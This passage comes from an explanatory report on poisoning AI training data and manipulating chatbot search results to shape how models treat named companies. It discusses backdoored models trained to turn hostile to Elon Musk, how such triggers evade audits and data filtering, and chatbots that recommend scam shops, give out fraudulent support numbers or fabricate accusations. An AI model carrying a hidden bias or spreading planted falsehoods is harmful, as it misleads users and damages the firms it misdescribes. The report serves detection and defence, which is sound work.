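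CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given these names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. The prompts also named several companies, but the effects CrowdStrike highlighted all involved politically sensitive groups and places.

Most descriptions of a customer may not affect how secure a model's code is. *SecDrift* (2026) found that naming an industry in the prompt had no significant effect. Vulnerability rates varied more between models, from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that reliably produced code. This does not contradict CrowdStrike's result, because an industry is much less specific than the name of a group or company.

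A rise from 19% to 27.2% would be hard for a customer to notice, because most of the code would still be sound and the normal rate is already high. CrowdStrike advises companies to test agents in the setting where they will use them, since general benchmarks are not enough. For Tarnbrook, that would mean testing with its own name and folders, and having someone review the agent's code before relying on it.

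## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Researchers ran all the training experiments described so far on models they controlled. It is harder to find out whether a real attacker has poisoned a developer's training data to change how a model treats a company. An investigator can search a dataset for planted material or trace a chatbot's false answer back to its cause. Nearly all the public cases began with a false answer, but the most careful investigation was a search of image datasets.

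### A search for altered pictures

Carlini and colleagues thought someone might already have bought expired domains to change the pictures in a dataset, because the weakness had existed for years and was easy to exploit. They looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different pictures.

The original files were available for CC-3M. Among domains with more than ten pictures, only the one that served advertisements fitted the pattern. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, added two more. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had temporarily let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their pictures.

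LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original pictures, only numerical summaries of what they showed. The team compared these summaries with its own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures had changed by this measure, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. Many of these domains still had the same owner, and others were up for sale.

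This search could have missed a careful attacker. The team examined only the 700 most altered LAION-400M domains, about one in a thousand of those with changed pictures. Someone targeting a single company might need only a thousand pictures on a few small sites, which would not rank among those 700. The search would also have missed anyone who hacked a site or paid its owner, because the domain would not have changed hands, and anyone who restored the original pictures before the team's next download. The search is good evidence that nobody had carried out the attack crudely and on a large scale with pictures, but it provides no evidence about text.

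### Working back from a false answer

Outsiders cannot search a commercial chatbot's training data in this way, because the large developers do not release it. They can still run two simple checks on a suspicious answer.

Two checks help show whether a chatbot found a false claim through web search or learned it in training. The first is timing. Developers need months to collect data, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that repeats a claim within days of its publication almost certainly found it through search. The second is to ask the same model the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it depended on the live web. If it remains, and the claim was online before the developer finished collecting data, the model may have learned it in training.

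Both checks leave gaps. A claim that appears in answers a year after publication could have come from either source. An answer that persists without search may be something the model made up, or something it learned from an honest mistake on a website rather than from planted text. Some products, such as the AI summaries on search pages, don't let users turn search off. The pages an answer cites are then often the best clue available, although a citation does not prove that the model relied on the page.

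### An invented wristband

Businesses now pay for favourable chatbot answers, much as they once paid for links. Sellers call the service generative engine optimisation (GEO). It includes honest work, such as publishing accurate product information, but also planting false praise.

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster exposed dishonest generative engine optimisation (GEO) in its annual television gala on consumer rights. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, recounts how its reporters invented a wristband called Apollo-9, with features that included quantum-entanglement sensors. They fed more than a dozen promotional articles about it into a GEO system, and within hours two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that it took days. Even days would be far too short for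 the models to have been trained on the articles, so they must have found them by searching.

ByteDance replied that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said that its Qwen model's core reasoning capability was not affected. That could be true even if the model had recommended the wristband, because a chatbot can summarise false pages without any change to its weights.

The wristband was a harder test than the made-up claims that Guerra and colleagues planted, because the web has plenty of pages about real smart wristbands. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily, describes a similar case involving Chinese liquor. After articles on small websites rated an obscure brand above the famous Moutai and Wuliangye, several AI services included it in their top-ten lists. A planted product can evidently get into a list despite well-known rivals, though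 appearing in a list is easier than becoming the final recommendation. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, made the broader claim that paying clients could make almost any product appear prominently, but two examples cannot establish that.

### What the sellers promise

A brand may need to spend only about 2,000 yuan (roughly $290) to appear in a chatbot's answer, according to *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么* (宋 and 王, 2026), an investigation by China's National Business Daily. Caixin Global's article, an AI-generated digest, describes listed companies that meet sellers of generative engine optimisation (GEO) before announcing their earnings and pay them about 50,000 yuan a quarter. The sellers guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the results will see the client's version. They also offer to plant damaging information about competitors. These are sales promises,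 not measurements, and sellers have every reason to exaggerate them.

Estimates of the size of the trade are equally doubtful. The research firm iiMedia put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and expected it to reach $13.6 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Caixin Global cites another firm that expects the GEO market to reach only $7.3 billion by 2031, so the two firms must be counting different things.

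The sellers' own working habits suggest that they influence search results rather than training. One manager told the broadcaster's reporters that the firm had to keep publishing fresh material because AI algorithms update every week, as aritang, a blogger, relates. Text that had changed a model's weights would keep its effect until a new model replaced the old one. (The advice also brings in repeat fees.)

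Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the Beijing Youth Daily that people should first find out whether a problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. He compared the usual case to giving the model a doctored reference room. Underhill (2026) reports in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that researchers at Lasso Security also influenced answers without compromising the underlying models.

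Public accounts often blur the distinction between poisoning training data and manipulating web search results. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) describes the Chinese trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO) as poisoning training data. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, applies a similar label to a prank by a BBC journalist, who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Schneier quotes the journalist's account that leading chatbots repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later, which is too soon for training to be the cause. Caixin Global's digest cites the 250-document experiment as confirmation of the danger from GEO, although that experiment concerned pretraining and the digest attributes GEO's success to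 web search.

### Fines that required no proof of an effect

Chinese regulators have begun to punish some of the sellers. In October 2026 the Shenzhen market regulator announced a 50,000-yuan fine (about $7,000) for a small GEO firm that had invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms to get its advertising into chatbot answers. The technology news site IT Home (IT之家) reported the case in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

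A Beijing regulator had fined Baifu Technology, which sells GEO services, the same amount in June. 杨 (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, reports that inspectors found Baifu had paid for its own award plaques and invented a 49% market share and an overall score of 99.6. It then placed these figures on several platforms to improve its position in AI search. It had served only 27 companies and could not prove that its work for them had succeeded. Baifu accepted the penalty but said that the problem concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no customers.

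These cases document planted falsehoods but not their effect on any model. The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that false commercial publicity can be illegal under Chinese law even if no chatbot repeats it. A regulator would need more evidence to show that someone had disrupted an AI service by technical means. Because a chatbot's answers vary, 陈 and 朱 would not accept a single answer as proof of such disruption. They suggest combining repeated tests at different times with records of what the firm published and when.

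In March 2026 China had no rules specifically for GEO, so the regulators relied on general competition law. By June the national internet regulator had made "AI data poisoning" a priority in an enforcement campaign, according to the Beijing Youth Daily. The newspaper uses the term for interference with either training or retrieval.

### False telephone numbers for real companies

The largest documented campaign against named firms gets chatbots to give out false customer-service numbers. The Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz exposed the fraud, which became known as Dark Sourcery, in September 2026. For example, a traveller who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight receives the number of a call centre that poses as the airline's. The staff sound professional and offer real help, but they charge far more than the official fees.

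The researchers detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Thousands of new posts appeared every day. The 374 are brands that the scammers targeted, and the article has no figure for how often a chatbot gave out a false number for one of them.

Globes reports no test with web search switched off, so the evidence on the cause is indirect. The constant supply of new posts suggests that the models find the numbers through web search, since new posts would not be needed if the models had learned the numbers in training. Telephone numbers are also poorly suited to being planted through training, because a single wrong digit makes them useless. However, archived copies of the posts stay online after the originals have gone, and the researchers believe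 that AI systems still draw on them. A training crawler could collect the same copies.

The companies did little in response to the warnings. Most of the targeted firms that the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems. Google classed reports of misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary between queries. Variation makes a complaint harder to investigate but is a weak reason to dismiss it, since many customers can still be cheated if a false number appears in one answer out of twenty.

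The security company Aurascape has separately reported planted support phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. Both products search the web to compose their answers, so the numbers again more likely came from retrieved pages than from training data.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a similar problem with fraudulent shops. A company called Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When the chatbots included such a site, they recommended it 57% of the time and warned against it only 9% of the time. They seemed most likely to replace smaller brands' shops with scam sites. This fits the suspicion that a firm like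 Tarnbrook, the invented kettle maker, is more exposed than a famous one, though here the weakness probably lies in search rather than training. Podqi's results also do not show that the fake shops' owners meant to influence chatbots. Such shops existed long before chatbots, and their owners may have been targeting only human shoppers and ordinary search engines.

### The Pravda network

States have the patience to poison training data, and the pro-Russian Pravda network has raised the most suspicion of such poisoning.

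NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, carried out the audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. Seven of the ten cited particular articles from the network, which suggests that they were searching the web for at least some responses. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread and asked about some of them with leading questions. The one-third figure therefore reflects how chatbots respond to known falsehoods more than how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

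Alyukov and colleagues got much lower figures when they tested four chatbots. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning. These references appeared mainly in answers on narrow subjects that better sources had neglected, so the researchers blamed these data voids rather than a deliberate flood of text.

If the network has flooded training data, developers need to filter out its content, but if data voids are to blame, reliable publishers could do more by covering the neglected subjects. Neither audit shows whether any model learned the stories in training, because neither separated what the models already knew from what they found on the web.

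Data voids may also matter in training, because a propaganda site supplies a larger share of the training text on a subject few other sites cover. Alyukov and colleagues' results are evidence against the network having changed chatbots' answers in general, but they do not rule out an effect on obscure subjects.

The most relevant evidence about training comes from the makers of the TildeOpen model, who removed the network's sites from their data. Their account shows that this kind of text can reach a developer's filters, but not what happened at companies that may not have looked for it.

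### Volunteers and a false death

Some people try to mislead AI systems as a protest. The Reddit group r/poison, which started in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026). Following a group takes one click, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many people try to mislead AI systems.

The campaigners' best-known success came in June 2026, when the AI search feature of DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, falsely told users that US president Donald Trump had died of rabies. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the story to another group name, r/poisonai, and says in an AI-generated explanation that poisoned training data influenced the answer.

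The details point to retrieval instead. The story gave 7 June as the date of death, and the OECD's entry dates from 25 June, which leaves less than three weeks for the whole episode. The answer also cited sources, including the site of WKNA 49, which had published the Reddit story as real news, according to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. DuckDuckGo's tool later stopped presenting the story as true, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. A quick correction is normal when an answer depends on search results, though a company can also block a particular answer without retraining the model.

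Publicity about the hoax may now protect future models from it. Web crawls for training data will collect articles about the hoax as well as the hoax itself, so a later model has a good chance of learning that the story was false. The same applies to Apollo-9 and the hot-dog ranking. If no journalist noticed a false claim about Tarnbrook, there would be no such articles to correct it.

### What is documented and what is alleged

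The cases can be sorted by the strength of the evidence for each cause.

| Case | Evidence on the cause | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures in CC-3M and LAION-400M | A search of the data found nothing malicious | No sign of an attack |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Effect within hours or days | Retrieval |
| Hot-dog ranking | Effect in less than 24 hours | Retrieval |
| Trump rabies story | Effect within three weeks; the answer cited web pages | Retrieval |
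| Dark Sourcery | New posts every day | Probably retrieval |
| Risky shops in Podqi's test | No test of the cause | Probably retrieval, perhaps with no intent to influence AI |
| Pravda network | Some answers cited its articles | Retrieval in some answers; training alleged but not shown |

This sorting relies on timing and citations because none of the accounts describes the more direct test of turning off the model's web search. The accounts document planted text and false answers well. The claim that planted text changed a model's weights remains an allegation, and the people who make it have often misused the word "training".

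### Why a successful case would be hard to recognise

If someone poisoned a model's training data against Tarnbrook, the firm would have much less evidence than in the cases above. The planted page might have disappeared a year before the model's release. When a chatbot answers from its training, it gives no link to the source text, and the large developers' public summaries of their training data are too vague to show whether they collected a particular page. If the page is still online, the chatbot may also find it through search, so training and search could both have influenced the same answer.

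A small bias would be difficult even to detect. In Graf and colleagues' largest models, the planted preference that remained after instruction tuning was at most about three percentage points. Suppose an older version of a chatbot prefers Tarnbrook's rival in half of all comparisons and a new version does so in 53%. A standard formula gives the number of answers an investigator would need from each version to detect the difference reliably:

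n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the starting share (0.5) and d is the change (0.03). The two constants limit false alarms to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The investigator would need about 4,400 answers from each version, and more if answers to similar questions tend to agree. A detected difference would not show that poisoning caused it, because developers also change their data and post-training between versions. Parikh's results suggest that ordinary post-training can shift brand choices by far more than three points without any poison.

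A backdoor would leave clearer evidence, because a model that produces gibberish or runs a strange command when a company is named is obviously faulty. But if the trigger is a rare string rather than the company's name, the attacker may be the only person who ever uses it.

The two causes may also become harder to tell apart over time. Lian warned the Beijing Youth Daily about what the article calls "synthetic consensus", in which AI-generated text goes online and later models retrieve it, cite it and train on it. Many pages then appear to agree when they are all copies of one original. A future model might learn a false rating of Tarnbrook's kettles from other people's summaries of it. An investigator who found the claim in the model's memory might then be unable to trace it to the person who first published it, or to tell whether that person meant to affect training.

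## How a developer or a targeted organisation can find and undo the damage

If someone poisoned a model against Tarnbrook, the invented kettle maker, the firm would know which name to test but could not see the training data. The developer, which has the data, would have no particular reason to check that name among the millions of others in it.

### Why a name is hard to find

Auditors often look for a backdoor by giving a model many possible triggers and watching for strange behaviour. This method suits triggers that are rare strings, but a company's name is ordinary text, and an unfavourable answer about a company is not strange in itself, since some companies deserve one. To detect this kind of poisoning, an auditor would have to ask about the right company and know what a fair answer looks like.

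In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well such searches work. They fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to make about 800 backdoored models. For each set-up they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poison. They assumed the auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and does not know the trigger.

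The researchers trained one group of models to be hostile to Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him, without a special trigger word. The table gives the share of answers about Musk that were hostile to him, for the most strongly affected version of each model.

| Model | Prompt named Musk | Prompt did not name him |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63% | 0% |
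| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 92% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 0% |

The researchers counted only hostility towards Musk, so the last column doesn't show whether the models also became hostile to other executives.

The simplest search worked best. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Each test takes about 3.6 million responses, and a real auditor would have to think of the trigger to include it in the list. Three methods that construct triggers automatically never found the real one. They produced strings that got past the model's safety training but didn't resemble the real trigger.

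A high score did not prove that a candidate was the trigger either. In one model, 97% of random candidates set off the misbehaviour. The team could remove most of these false alarms by measuring how each candidate affected the model's weights, but they would still need to have the right candidate. Hughes and colleagues call the Musk attack the stealthiest they tested, because neither a token search nor an auditor who did not already suspect the target would find it.

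Two clues might help an auditor detect poisoning. First, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases on 97% of prompts. If poison about a company spreads to similar companies in the same way, an auditor might detect it by testing a few firms in each industry. Second, models with planted hostility scored up to 10 percentage points higher than their clean controls on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer watching only for falling scores would miss this change, and an auditor without a clean control would have no score to compare against.

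These detection rates are probably too optimistic for web poisoning. In those tests, the poison made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, usually 10%, and its effects were much stronger than the few percentage points that Graf and colleagues measured after instruction tuning. Developers also cannot rely on checking the data instead of the model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that planted sentiment about an entity can survive filtering of the fine-tuning data.

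### Comparing answers about similar companies

A developer can ask the model the same questions about several companies of similar size in the same trade, changing only the name. If the model treats Tarnbrook much worse than Fenwold, a rival invented for this example, and public information about the two firms does not explain the difference, the developer has a reason to inspect the training data.

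Strong effects can be found this way with few answers. Hughes and colleagues needed only 60 prompts about Musk to measure theirs. A 20-point shift takes about 100 answers from each side of the comparison, by the same formula that gives about 4,400 for a three-point shift.

Screening every company for small shifts is much harder. Checking 10,000 companies for a three-point shift would take about 44 million answers from each version of the model. At the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the developer would also flag about 500 companies that nobody had targeted. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more answers. Developers could reasonably screen every company for large differences and check for small ones only when a company complains.

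Finding a comparable company is also difficult. A model may describe Tarnbrook less favourably than a competitor because Tarnbrook's kettles are worse, and an invented brand makes a poor baseline because models tend to favour familiar brands. An older version of the same model is often a better comparison. If only the new version describes Tarnbrook unfavourably, the developer can start with the documents about the firm that entered the corpus between the two versions, although a change in post-training could also be responsible.

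### Tracing an answer to training documents

A developer with access to the whole training corpus can look for the source of a suspicious answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. The tool sorts the training text into an index in advance so that it can search for any phrase quickly. It finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents that contain each passage. For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the address of the original web page.

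The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In the speed test, it ran on one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, far less equipment than training a model requires.

Liu and colleagues warn that finding a matching document does not prove that the model learned the answer from it. In 98 test conversations, an AI judge considered the first document relevant 63% of the time. Some methods estimate each document's influence on an answer, but they take too much computing power for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

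The tool can also miss the true source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source highly, because each changed name interrupted the match. A model poisoned against Tarnbrook could similarly criticise the firm in words that no training document contains.

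Searching the corpus for the company's name avoids that problem. If there were 50 honest documents about Tarnbrook and 250 poisoned ones, a person could read them all in a few days. For a brand mentioned in 500,000 documents, the developer would need software to pick out suspicious groups, such as many similar texts that appeared at about the same time. To test whether such a group affects how a model treats the brand, the developer could train two small models, one with those documents and one without, and compare them.

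Developers of closed models can use the same methods privately, because the tool works with any model whose provider has the full training data. Tarnbrook can't search that data itself, so it depends on the developer agreeing to do so.

### Planting a harmless test

A developer can poison its own model to find out how exposed it is. Godey and colleagues, for example, planted harmless backdoors in Gaperon for research. To test for poison about companies, a developer could invent a firm, add a known number of false texts about it to the raw crawl, and count how many survive each filter. After training, the developer can ask the model about the firm.

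Testing with false texts about an invented firm needs little data, but each full training run gives only one result, and it comes too late to protect that model. Trials on small models are quicker but may mislead, because in the experiments on pretraining poison, larger models kept less of a planted brand preference but were more likely to carry out a planted command. An invented firm also has no honest coverage to compete with the false texts, so the test may exaggerate the risk to a famous company.

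The developer should keep the false texts in its private copy of the data, because other developers could collect them if they were on the public web. The planted behaviour must also be harmless enough to leave in the released model, where users may discover it.

A developer can also use test backdoors to check how good its auditors are. One team could choose the name and plant the texts while another searches for the effect without knowing the name. This would be more realistic than the test in *ToxScreen*, where the real trigger was always on the list of candidates.

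### Correcting the model or training a new one

Finding the affected name first is important because the developer may then need far fewer examples to repair the model by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor with 100 examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour, whereas removing a backdoor from another model with untargeted clean data took about 100,000 examples.

None of these experiments corrected a model's opinion of a company, which may be harder to do well. Training the model on favourable answers about Tarnbrook could replace one bias with another. It would be safer to use accurate, balanced answers and then test the model on new questions, including some about Fenwold. A model that has learned only to avoid the tested questions might still disparage Tarnbrook in other answers.

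Removing parts of the network is not a good substitute. Hughes and colleagues tried this on models that became extremely negative after a trigger. Removing half of certain components lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Removing 90% made the attack succeed more often than before (61% to 81%), even though the models now scored no better than chance on MMLU.

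The most thorough remedy is to delete the poison documents and pretrain the model again, but developers are unlikely to repeat the largest stage of training for one organisation. If all the poison entered late in training, the developer could restart from a version saved before then. If the poison documents are scattered through the whole corpus, there may be no clean version to restart from.

A developer would probably fine-tune the current model or block the false answer, then exclude the poisoned documents from the next model's training data, which is possible only if someone has found them. If the poisoned model is an agent, restricting what it can do is more urgent than any of these repairs.

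### Keeping records and reporting the problem

An organisation can start monitoring before anything goes wrong. Tarnbrook could ask the main chatbots a fixed set of questions every month and whenever a new model comes out, with web search on and off. It should save each question and full answer with the date, the model's version and any cited pages. Asking the same questions about Fenwold helps distinguish a change in how the model treats Tarnbrook from a general change in the model.

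Two related German publishers used records like these in a case against Google. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), someone searched on 20 January 2026 for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced similar accusations. The court accepted emails with the saved overviews attached, and a printout of a later search, as sufficient evidence of what Google had displayed.

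Google was slow to act. On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent a formal letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar overview. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

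A report to a developer should go through the official channel from the start and include how often the false answer appears. A chatbot's answers vary, so a record of the same falsehood in 12 out of 100 answers is harder to dismiss than a single screenshot.

Correcting public sources can also help, but only if they caused the problem. In the Munich case, the first source cited was a law firm's warning about another company. It did not mention the publishers, and Google's AI had connected them to that company itself. If a false page about Tarnbrook exists, Tarnbrook can ask the site's owner to correct it and can also publish accurate information itself. These steps mainly help search-based answers and future models.

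Tarnbrook should also check whether its shop platform blocks AI crawlers by default, because blocking them would keep its accurate product information out of future training data. Secretly editing Wikipedia or commissioning fake reviews would also be manipulation, even if the purpose was to correct a lie.

### Suing over a false answer

The Munich court ruled in the publishers' favour on 28 May 2026 and prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed statements. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the ruling is an interim injunction and that Google planned to appeal.

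German courts had treated ordinary search engines as indirectly responsible for other people's pages, and required them to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it is a newly worded evaluation of the sources. In this case, it included accusations that appeared in none of them. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court ruled that the chance to check a statement does not excuse the company that made it.

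This reasoning could help a victim of poisoning because it does not depend on why the answer was false. Tarnbrook would not have to prove that anyone had poisoned the model or find the person who did. But the case concerned a search feature, and a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover something a chatbot learned in training. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Hamburg court has already applied personality rights law to a chatbot's fabrication.

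Unfair-competition law offers another route. Vetrugno cites a Frankfurt decision that accepted liability under this law in principle. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic-treatment company responsible for the answers of its own website chatbot. That ruling is not final because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Under the ruling, Fenwold might also sue Tarnbrook if Tarnbrook put a poisoned chatbot on its website and the chatbot made false claims about Fenwold.

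Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems say. But on 1 June 2026, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected an application by a company in a perfume group over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The company relied on trademark and unfair-competition law, so the decision does not contradict the Munich ruling on false accusations.

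In July 2026, Google failed to end a US defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but does not make Google liable, and the claimant is a person rather than a firm.

The claimants in Munich and Hamm, like Starbuck, sued the company that ran the AI system, not someone who had planted text. The Munich judges noted that the publishers could not sue the source websites, because those sites had never made the false accusations. Poisoning may be different, because the planter may have published the lie on a web page. Tarnbrook could then sue over the page under ordinary law if it could identify the author, without having to prove any effect on a model. Planting content in this way led to fines for false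 publicity in China, and to William Stanley's conviction in the United States for his campaign against a Dallas firm.

A planted preference would be harder to challenge in court than a false fact. The Munich court restated the German rule that a company need not normally tolerate false factual claims, while opinions have broader protection. A court can test whether "Tarnbrook's kettles catch fire" is true. But if poisoned training data leads a model to say "I would choose Fenwold", that is closer to an opinion, and Tarnbrook may have no false statement to sue over.

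An injunction may not repair the model, because a developer could comply by blocking the prohibited statements and leave the model's weights and any related bias unchanged.

### What governments recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025), government guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning of web data. It repeats Carlini and colleagues' cost estimates and recommends their defences, including checking hashes and copying pages in random order.

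The guidance also recommends that developers keep a signed record of where their data came from and every change to it. This would help them trace false claims about Tarnbrook to particular pages and remove those pages from the next corpus. Organisations that use someone else's model should ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. This certification has limited value, because a developer who has not looked for poisoned data may know of none and can truthfully sign.

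The agencies suggest trusting web-crawled material that appears on many different websites, and advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact filtering methods and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

The agencies also recommend adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely weakened a backdoor with a rare trigger, although it may work better when the trigger is a company's name. The agencies tell operators that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack. This is useful for a system that should be stable, but a chatbot's answers can change abruptly with every new version, and poison from pretraining would also arrive with a new version.

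The agencies' advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own work. Tarnbrook can follow all of it and still be harmed by a poisoned model that its customers use.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, gives developers and regulators common terms for poisoning and its countermeasures. NIST describes it as "voluntary guidance". The NSA document is also advice, so a developer can ignore either without penalty unless a contract or law requires compliance.

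The binding rules are more general. They include competition and personality law, which can apply to false statements about a firm, and the EU requirement to publish summaries of training data. The Munich injunction also binds Google unless a court lifts it.
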